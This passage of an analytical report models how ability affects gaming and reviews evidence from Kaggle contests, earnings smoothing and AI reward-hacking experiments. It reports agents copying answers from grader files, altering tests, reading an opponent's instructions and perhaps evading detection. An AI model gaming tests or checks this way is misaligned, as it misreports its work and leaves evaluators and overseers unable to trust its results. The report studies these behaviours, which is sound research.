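In both models, one agent's choice does not affect another's reward, but in a contest it does, because only one person wins the prize for the best score. *On Benchmark Hacking in ML Contests* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) models contests in which people try to build the best predictive model. The paper appeared in April, and its September revision is titled *Performance Manipulation*.

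Each contestant divides his work between two kinds of effort. The host wants creative effort, such as designing a new method for the problem. Mechanistic effort, such as trying thousands of settings for a standard method, raises the score without improving the model's performance on future problems by as much. The cost depends only on total effort, as when studying and cheating draw on the same energy, but each kind of effort has diminishing returns, so a contestant may do both. A contestant's "type" is his private ability, which raises the return to creative effort but doesn't change the return to mechanistic effort.

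A simplified version shows what follows. Let *x* units of creative effort add type × ln(1 + *x*) to the score, and let *y* units of mechanistic effort add ln(1 + *y*). Suppose a contestant puts in 1 unit of effort in total when working alone and 3 units in a contest. (In the paper, contestants choose their total effort.)

| Type | Alone: creative | Alone: mechanistic | Contest: creative | Contest: mechanistic |
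|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0.43 | 2.57 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2.75 | 0.25 |

Working alone, types below 0.5 do only mechanistic work, types above 2 do only creative work, and those in between do both. Qiu and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general. They define benchmark hacking as a contestant's response to competition when it raises his mechanistic effort but not his creative effort. In the table, only type 0.2 hacks. They also prove that types below some threshold always hack and types above it do not.

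This runs against the idea that ability favours gaming. The direction comes from the assumption about type, not from the contest itself. Greater ability is assumed to make improvement more productive but not gaming, so in the terms of step one, the gaming elasticity is zero. If the return to mechanistic effort were instead multiplied by the square of type, the pattern for people working alone would reverse exactly, with types below 0.5 doing only creative work and types above 2 doing only mechanistic work.

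Behaviour does not jump at the threshold either. In the simplified contest, the threshold is at type 0.25, and creative effort rises gradually from zero above it. Hacking, as defined, is also rarer than mechanistic effort. An agent of type 1 triples his mechanistic effort in the contest but does not count as a hacker, because his creative effort triples too.

That affects the paper's advice that hosts should give more of the prize money to the top ranks. Qiu and colleagues prove that steeper prizes reduce the range of types who hack. Steeper prizes make everyone aim for a higher score, and because mechanistic work has diminishing returns, more people then do some creative work. If total effort in the example rises from 3 units to 7, type 0.2 starts doing half a unit of creative work and so stops counting as a hacker, but his mechanistic effort rises from 3 units to 6.5.

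Greater personal ability moves people towards creative work, but the model also contains one kind of ability that favours gaming, the capability of the AI tools available to everyone. Better tools raise only the return to mechanistic effort. If they double that return, the two thresholds for people working alone rise from 0.5 and 2 to 1 and 4, so fewer people do any creative work. With good enough tools nobody does, and one can no longer tell from scores who is able.

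Qiu and colleagues tested the model on 28 contests held between 2010 and 2021 on Kaggle, a competition website. They used a language model to count creative and mechanistic techniques in 1,308 submitted programs, and used Kaggle's "expert" rank for coding to measure ability. Within the same contest, experts used 0.41 more creative techniques than non-experts (the average was about 0.9). They also used 0.07 fewer mechanistic techniques (the average was about 13), but this difference was well within the margin of error.

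These counts measure gaming only loosely. Filling in missing values counts as mechanistic, although it is ordinary, honest work. A stronger language model rechecked the techniques labelled creative and confirmed only 63 per cent of them, and the final counts use its labels. The expert rank depends on how many votes a person's published programs receive, so it reflects popularity as well as skill.

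The study also estimates how much each technique adds to the score, which comes closer to measuring costs than most evidence on people. Each creative technique is associated with 0.86 extra percentage points for non-experts and 1.30 for experts, and each mechanistic technique with 0.05 and 0.08. Qiu and colleagues conclude that ability matters more for creative work, because only the creative returns differ detectably between the two groups, and only at the 10 per cent level. But the relative cost of gaming, *r*, depends on the ratio of the two returns. Experts' creative return is 52 per cent higher and their mechanistic return 59 per cent higher, so on these figures *r* hardly changes with ability. The mechanistic estimate is too imprecise to show whether this is right. The regression also has no separate term for being an expert, so both differences may partly reflect experts' higher scores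 overall.

### Telling a switch from a mix

An examiner cannot tell the two cases apart from averages, so she needs data on individuals. She can start with the distribution of gaming shares among students of the same ability. At *a* = 4, the average share was 50 per cent in both classes described earlier. In the class where each student switches, the distribution has two peaks, with half the students at zero and half at 100 per cent, while the class of identical students who mix has a single peak at 50 per cent.

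If students mix and differ in their costs, the single peak widens. With a curvature of 2 and the same variation in costs as before, two thirds of students have shares between 33 and 67 per cent. With a curvature of 1.1, only a quarter have shares between 10 and 90 per cent, so the distribution has two peaks although every student mixes a little. As curvature falls, the distribution changes from one peak to two at about 1.5. Two peaks therefore show that students' shares respond steeply relative to how much their costs differ, but not that those costs are exactly linear.

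The test also needs enough observations of each choice. On an exam with one question, every student either copies the answer or does not, so the shares are always zero or 100 per cent. With ten questions, a student who copies each answer with a probability of one half will copy between three and seven of them 89 per cent of the time, and almost never all or none. Pooling separate choices can make a student who switches look like one who mixes. A student who buys three essays and writes seven has a gaming share of 30 per cent over the year, though he made an all-or-nothing choice each time. Poor detection can cause the same error, because a student who copied everything looks like an even mixer if the examiner finds only half of it.

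Following the same students as their ability grows gives stronger evidence. Suppose a class improves from *a* = 3 to *a* = 5. If students switch, 28 per cent of them go from never cheating to only cheating, and the rest do not change. If they are the identical mixers of the first table, each student's gaming share rises from about 34 to 63 per cent. The average rises by nearly the same amount in both cases, but the individual records are very different.

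Following individuals also helps separate the effect of ability from other differences between people. Suppose abler students tend to have more scruples, so that the typical constant in the cost of cheating is 4*a* instead of 16. At every ability level, half of the students then cheat, so ability appears to make no difference when different students are compared. Each student who now studies would still switch to cheating if his own ability rose far enough while his scruples stayed the same. However, other things also change while people are followed over time. A student two years older may have heard about a new way to cheat.

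An examiner can avoid the wait by holding ability fixed and making the honest work harder in small steps. Suppose a student has an ability of 2, so that cheating costs him twice as much per point as studying. If his costs are linear, he studies until the work is twice as hard and then only cheats. If his costs have a curvature of 2, his gaming share rises from 33 per cent to 50 per cent when the work is twice as hard and to 67 per cent when it is four times as hard. The examiner should plot each student separately, because students who switch sharply will do so at different levels of difficulty, and their average will again be smooth. She must also make sure that the harder questions are no harder to copy, and shuffle their order so that practice does not look like an effect of difficulty.

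Conversely, a pass-or-fail measure can make a gradual change look like a sharp switch. Suppose the examiner labels a student a cheat if he gets more than half of his points by copying. The label of a student with a curvature of 2 flips from honest to cheat as *a* rises from 3.9 to 4.1, although his gaming share rises by only 1.2 percentage points.

Such a label can also put a real jump in the wrong place. With the set-up cost of 1 from step three, the student's gaming share jumped from zero to 26 per cent at *a* = 1.41, but the examiner would not label him a cheat until *a* = 4. In a class with varied costs, the label hides whether students switch or mix. Each student's gaming share passes one half at the crossing whatever the curvature, so the examiner would label 16, 50 and 84 per cent of students as cheats at abilities of 2, 4 and 8 in either case.

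Measuring whether gaming succeeds, instead of how much effort goes into it, can also produce an apparent jump. If a way of cheating has ten steps and fails when any step goes wrong, a student who gets each step right 80 per cent of the time succeeds 11 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step he succeeds 60 per cent of the time, though he may be trying equally hard in both cases.

### Able managers and smooth earnings

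Company accounts offer some of the best data on ability and manipulation in people. Managers can make profits look steadier than they are by shifting income or spending between years, which accountants call earnings smoothing. Demerjian, Lewis-Western and McVay (2017), in *How Does Intentional Earnings Smoothing Vary With Managerial Ability?*, studied 13,153 company-years from 3,523 companies between 1995 and 2013.

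Their ability score measures how much revenue a management team generates from its firm's resources compared with other teams in the industry, after removing the effect of firm characteristics. They count managers as high-ability if their scores are in the top quarter of their industry for two years running. Their smoothing index combines four signs of intervention over three years: unusual accounting adjustments, unusual cash flow, unusual production and unusual discretionary spending such as research.

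Across firms, high-ability managers score 0.43 higher on the index, which has a standard deviation of about 1. Within the same firm over time, the difference is only 0.125, which Demerjian and colleagues say moves a firm up the ranking by about half a decile. Most of the difference between firms therefore reflects something other than who was in charge.

The within-firm comparison rules out explanations based on fixed features of a company, but it does not show that ability caused the smoothing. Demerjian and colleagues had no natural experiment, such as managers leaving for reasons unrelated to the business, so they predicted each team's ability from the average ability of managers in the same metropolitan area. They again found that abler managers smooth more. This method works only if local ability has no other connection with smoothing, which is hard to guarantee where a region specialises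 in one industry. The ability score may also partly reflect smoothing, because a manager who cuts spending to lift this year's profit might appear to get more revenue from fewer resources.

None of these estimates measures a cost. Demerjian and colleagues expect able managers to find less costly ways to smooth earnings, because they forecast earnings better and know which adjustments to make. That would fit a unit cost of gaming that falls as ability rises. But able managers may also smooth more because they gain more from it. They found some sign of this in firms close to breaching the terms of a loan, though only at the 10 per cent significance level.

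Smoothing by able managers is also a doubtful case of gaming in the sense used here. The same study found that it was associated with better operating performance in later years, and found no evidence that these managers used it for insider trading or perks. *Managerial Ability and Income Smoothing* likewise finds that abler managers smooth more, and that their smoothing makes reported earnings more informative about future cash flows. Demerjian, Lewis-Western and colleagues (2013), in *Managerial Ability and Earnings Quality*, found that firms with abler managers had to correct their published accounts less often and made smaller errors in estimating bad debts. If smoothed profits are a better guide to the future, some of the effort put into smoothing is closer to improvement than to gaming.

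The smoothing study does not show the shape of the response either. It compares only two groups of managers, and any two points fit a switch, a gradual mix or an onset in between. Its index also adds up three years of decisions, so a manager who intervened heavily in one year could score the same as one who intervened a little in each of the three.

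## What experiments on AI systems show

A coding agent asked to write a program that passes a set of tests faces the same choice as the student. It can write a program that does the job (improvement) or exploit the tests, for instance by looking up the expected answers (gaming). AI researchers usually call gaming "reward hacking". Greater capability may lower the unit costs of both improvement and gaming, as ability does in the running example.

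Nobody observes those costs directly. The nearest substitute is the number of commands an agent runs, known as tool calls. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a log-analysis task that takes about eight tool calls to do honestly. In one run, OpenAI's o3 used two calls to find the answers in a file meant for the grader and copy them. If tool calls were the whole cost, *r* would be 0.25, and an agent with squared costs would have a gaming share of 80 per cent. Yet o3 exploited the scorer only about 13 per cent of the time in that family of tasks. For the same formula to give 13 per cent, *r* would have to be about 6.6, or 26 times as high. Either o3 usually doesn't notice the shortcut, or something besides the work involved discourages it from cheating.

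Training can add or remove that discouragement. *Countdown-Code* (2026) measured how often a small model, Qwen3-8B, exploited visible tests at two stages of training. The rate was 3 per cent after the model had learned from example solutions and 17 per cent after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from a score. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and initial training. The one trained mainly on examples exploited the scorer 0.6 per cent of the time, and the one trained by reinforcement learning did so 13.9 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning may also have made Qwen3-8B and the second DeepSeek model more capable, so neither comparison separates disposition from ability.

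In the model, disposition can multiply the cost of gaming by a number *m*, like the deterrent in step three, so that *r* = 4*m*/*a*. With squared costs and *m* = 1, the gaming share was 33 per cent at *a* = 2 and 67 per cent at *a* = 8. If the developer has trained the abler system to avoid exploits, so that its *m* is 10, its share is only 17 per cent. Exploitation then falls from the first system to the second even though greater ability lowers the relative cost of gaming. A comparison of finished systems shows the combined effect of ability and disposition.

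### Sudden changes in small agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made an early attempt to vary capability systematically in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents by reinforcement learning in four simulated settings: road traffic, a COVID outbreak, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. Each agent learned from one of nine flawed scores, while the experimenters separately recorded the true reward. They varied capability mainly by changing the size of the agent's neural network, with the largest between 100 and 10,000 times the size of the smallest. As a check, they also varied the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions and the accuracy of its observations.

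In one traffic simulation, agents were meant to keep journeys short but were scored on average speed. Agents with small networks merged their car onto the motorway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the slip road so that the many cars on the motorway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time because the people on the slip road were stuck.

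The true reward fell as networks grew for five of the nine scores. Pan and colleagues call four of these falls "phase transitions", meaning that the agent's behaviour changed in kind at some threshold and the true reward dropped sharply. The fifth fall, for a glucose controller that ignored the price of treatment, happened without a transition. The other four scores produced no fall. Similar training methods therefore led to no harm, gradual harm or sudden harm, depending on how the score was flawed.

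The design cannot distinguish a switch from a steep mix. Pan and colleagues marked the transitions on their plots but did not test statistically for a break. They also used few networks. A dataset they built from the same experiments has 23 agents for the traffic example and 13 for the COVID one, and it omits agents whose behaviour was hard to classify, the ones most likely to show a mix. If 13 networks were spread evenly over a hundredfold range of sizes, each would be about 1.5 times as large as the last. With a curvature of 1.1, the gaming share in step two rose from 10 to 90 per cent while ability grew by 55 per cent. If ability rises in proportion to size, only one or two of the 13 networks would fall within that range, and the gradual change would look like a jump.

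The smaller networks may have been unable to find or carry out the exploit, rather than skipping it because it wasn't worth the effort. Pan and colleagues report that the score rose rapidly at the thresholds, but as step four showed, an agent that always finds its best plan switches without a jump in its score.

A threshold in model size may also depend on how the agent was trained. *SimHack* (2026) presents a method for predicting when detectable reward hacking will begin during training. The onset shifted when the experimenters changed the model size, the learning rate, the number of attempts per task or the order of the prompts, and the method's predictions followed these shifts.

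### Comparing models

Most experiments since 2025 compare finished language models. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took short programming problems and repairs to real software from the established benchmarks LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, respectively, and changed the tests to contradict the written specification. They told agents to follow the specification, so any agent that passed had cheated.

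OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the software repairs when one expected value in the tests was wrong, and on 54 per cent when two tests contradicted each other. It cheated on only 2.9 per cent of the short problems with one wrong value. The agents had more tools for the repairs, so the tasks alone may not explain the difference.

On the software repairs, more capable models generally cheated more. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite in the experiment described in step one, where stronger models had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests. The difficulty of gaming relative to honest work can explain both results. When a task can't be done honestly, greater ability can only help an agent cheat. On other tasks, it also makes honest work easier.

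However, more effort did not have the same effect as more ability. When Zhao and colleagues gave agents more steps to refine their programs, the typical gap never disappeared, and the largest gaps often grew.

In three other benchmarks, most tasks can be done honestly. Thaman tested 13 models on data processing, log analysis, program optimisation and file reconstruction. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* planted exploits in 21 games and tested 12 models. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, gave seven agents prediction problems in which exploiting a quirk of the data raised the public score but did not help on new data. Two language-model judges classed an average of 57 per cent of the runs as reward hacking.

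Comparing stronger and lighter models from the same company holds more constant than comparing companies, but the results point in different directions.

| Stronger and lighter model | Experiment | Stronger | Lighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | *Hack-Verifiable Environments* | 8.5% | 10.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Prasad and colleagues | 76.1% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Prasad and colleagues | 62.2% | 65.3% |
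| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash | Thaman | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | Thaman | 0% | 0% |

The two pairs from Prasad and colleagues have overlapping margins of error. Thaman says Gemini 2.5 Pro relies more on reinforcement learning than Flash, so the gap between them could come from training rather than ability. The small difference between the GPT models combines opposite effects. The lighter one exploited bugs in the games more often (40 against 28 per cent), but only the stronger one ever read or altered its opponent's instructions.

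Comparisons across companies don't show a clear trend either. The published averages in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* give a correlation of 0.33 between how often a model cheated and how often it won games without cheating, but only 0.08 if the weakest model is excluded. In Thaman's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 each completed about 88 per cent of tasks, but o3 exploited the scorer 11.8 per cent of the time and Opus never did. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of evaluation failures, draws no general conclusion about the effect of scale from such comparisons, because training, prompts and tasks differ along with the models.

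### When honest work becomes harder

Giving the same model harder tasks avoids this problem, because its ability and training stay the same. In the puzzle games described in step one, cheating became more common as honest play got harder. Thaman made a similar comparison with working tasks. The hard versions had more data, misleading files and tighter limits on time and memory, but offered the same opportunities to cheat. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls on the hard versions and 12 on the standard ones.

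All 13 models exploited the scorer more often on the hard versions. The last column of the table, calculated for this report, gives the factor by which the odds of exploitation rose. The odds are the rate of exploitation divided by the rate of honest work.

| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks | Rise in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 1.2% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 6.7 |
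| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% | 2.2 |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% | 1.9 |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% | 1.8 |

For the seven models that exploited the scorer more than 1 per cent of the time on standard tasks, the odds of exploiting it rose by a factor of 1.8 to 2.2, close to what squared costs predict. If we treat the exploit rate as a gaming share, the odds of gaming are 1/*r* when the curvature is 2, so making honest work 1.9 times as costly multiplies the odds by 1.9. With a curvature of 1.1, the same change would multiply them by nearly 700, and o3's rate would have risen from 12 to about 99 per cent.

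The match is limited evidence, because tool calls are a crude measure of cost and some of the printed rates cannot be exact. Thaman reports ten tasks of six steps for each model in each family. A single exploit in those 60 steps would give a rate of 1.7 per cent, yet some family rates are as low as 0.4 per cent. The direction of the change is the same for every model and is more reliable than its size.

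One result in the same paper looks more like a jump. When Thaman linked tasks into a chain, exploitation rose moderately as the chain grew to four tasks, then sharply at five. Thaman calls this a phase transition, but the fifth step is also the first whose result the agent cannot check for itself. Because the task changes abruptly at that point, the sharp rise does not necessarily mean that a small change in cost would also cause one.

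Prasad and colleagues made honest work easier by giving agents more data, which lets them find the real pattern more reliably. The overall rate of hacking fell from 71 per cent with 100 rows to 48 per cent with 100,000. The rate did not fall in the task where an agent could look up earlier results for the same user or device, perhaps because this shortcut still took the least work.

Another of their tasks had no real pattern to find, so if only costs mattered, every agent should have gamed it. The judges counted only 16 per cent of those runs as hacking. However, the judges disagreed more about this task than about the others, and under their instructions reading the answers counted as hacking only if the final program relied on them. Even so, many agents did not inflate the score when honest work could not raise it.

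Agents game less when gaming is made harder. When Thaman restricted access to grading files and checked intermediate steps, the average rate of exploitation fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, and agents still completed almost as many tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* also found less cheating when its planted exploits were harder to reach.

Agents may learn how much effort honest work takes only by trying it. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave nine models 20 repairs to large open-source programs, after removing the published solutions and cutting off internet access. Nearly every model still searched for a solution, usually after an honest attempt had stalled, and rarely on easy problems. The sample is small, and Gui measured difficulty by how much results varied between attempts, which identifies problems at the edge of a model's ability rather than the hardest ones.

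*Breaking Bad* (2026) looks for the same process inside the models and finds a pattern of internal activity associated with a task going badly. In a Qwen model, the pattern was stronger in runs that ended in cheating than in honest failures, starting about five turns before the cheating. Artificially strengthening the pattern led to more cheating. Moderately weakening it kept the agent trying honest repairs for longer, although the agent still treated the tests as impossible. In GPT-OSS, the pattern could be used to identify failing runs but not to tell which of them would cheat.

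An agent that games when its honest attempts stall will game less as its ability rises, if its tasks stay the same, because those attempts will stall less often.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* adds some evidence of a set-up cost. In runs of ten word games with a shared memory, agents often played several games before they first cheated, and then almost always cheated again. This pattern fits an exploit that takes work to find but little to reuse. It could also mean that some runs were prone to cheating from the start, or that the record of one exploit prompts the next.

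### Lower rates in newer models

In several comparisons, newer and more capable models exploited scorers less. In ImpossibleBench, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Zhong and colleagues saw a weaker improvement among OpenAI's models. Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the safety document published with it, reported that the model sometimes returned expected test values or changed test files instead of writing a general solution. In Thaman's standard tasks, 3.7 Sonnet exploited the scorer 3.9 per cent of the time, while Sonnet 4.5 never did and completed slightly more tasks.

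*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) reports the sharpest contrast. Ozer and Nti wrote 20 easy programming tasks, such as recognising a palindrome, each with one test that contradicted the specification. Each model attempted every task six times, under different combinations of pressure and warnings.

| Model | Attempts in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 120 |
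| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 120 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 of 120 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 of 120 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 of 120 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 of 120 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 of 120 |

Tasks this easy are unlikely to expose differences in programming ability, so the spread probably reflects how each model responds to conflicting instructions. The prompt told agents to follow the specification, but it also told them that a task would be accepted only when all the tests passed. When Ozer and Nti added that the specification took priority and that agents should leave the faulty test failing, none of the seven models cheated in 280 further attempts. The agents recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 97 per cent of cases, so the earlier cheating was not simply a failure to notice it.

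Zhong and colleagues found that cheating was similarly sensitive to wording. On the short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time under one prompt and 1 per cent under a stricter one. Letting agents stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's cheating on the contradictory software repairs from 54 to 9 per cent. In the theoretical model, these changes raise the cost of gaming or add a better alternative. Nobody knows how much they change the incentives, so a large drop in cheating doesn't show whether the underlying cost curve is steep.

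None of these studies varies training against exploitation while keeping the rest of the model the same, so they can't show whether that training caused the low Claude rates. The rates also aren't low for every kind of exploit. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate of any agent in the experiment by Prasad and colleagues, at 76 per cent, and its rate was still 73 per cent when the prompt warned against invalid shortcuts. A model may have learned to leave contradictory tests alone without learning to avoid a misleading pattern in data.

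### How cheating distorts measured ability

So far, this report has treated ability as a number the examiner already knows. For AI systems, she usually has to estimate it from test results, which cheating can distort.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, encountered this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard setup, and its time horizon depends heavily on how METR scores the attempts in which it cheated.

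| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. It normally counts cheating as failure. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, and 270 hours is far beyond the range its tasks can measure. METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

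None of the three scoring rules below recovers the share of tasks a model could solve honestly. Suppose a model could solve 60 of 100 tasks honestly, but cheats successfully on 30, mostly hard ones, of which it could have solved only 10. It solves the other 50 honestly. Counting cheating as failure gives a score of 50 per cent, and counting it as success gives 80 per cent. Discarding the 30 tasks gives 50 out of 70, or 71 per cent, which is too high because the remaining tasks are easier than average.

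The scoring rule can therefore create a trend in a plot of gaming against ability. If cheating counts as success, models that cheat more look more able, so gaming appears to rise with ability. Counting it as failure has the opposite effect. Researchers could avoid this by measuring ability on separate tasks that offer no way to cheat.

Undetected cheating causes a similar error, since it counts as success. METR warns that if future models show less misbehavior, they may have learned to evade detection.

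### Which response fits

The results of experiments that make honest work harder best fit a gradual mix, at least when averaged over many tasks. An agent could still switch sharply on each task, because switches at different points on different tasks could produce a smooth average, as they did across different students. Prasad and colleagues found that the same agent sometimes took a shortcut and sometimes did not on tasks built to the same design, which is evidence against a fixed switching point. But language models choose their words partly at random and each run used different data, so some variation would occur even with a fixed switching point.

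Some models might instead start exploiting the scorer only when tasks reach a certain difficulty. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 never exploited it on Thaman's standard tasks, but did in 1 to 2 per cent of cases on the hard ones. However, neither increase is statistically significant on its own, and the standard results are compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3 per cent, so a gradual rise from a very low rate would look the same.

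The evidence for a switch as ability rises comes mainly from Pan and colleagues. Their agents were far simpler than current language models, and those below the threshold may have been unable to carry out the exploit. For current models, it is unclear whether gaming rises or falls with ability. The models that researchers have compared differ in training and available exploits as well as ability, and a flat trend could occur because ability and training have opposite effects. The experiments also do not test Wang and Huang's conjectured threshold, because they do not measure whether more capable agents put more effort into weakening the evaluation itself.

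To decide between the responses, researchers would need models of many sizes from one family, all trained the same way. They could then use the tests described in the previous section to see whether each model switches or mixes, and compare sizes to see whether greater ability moves a model towards the exploit or away from it.
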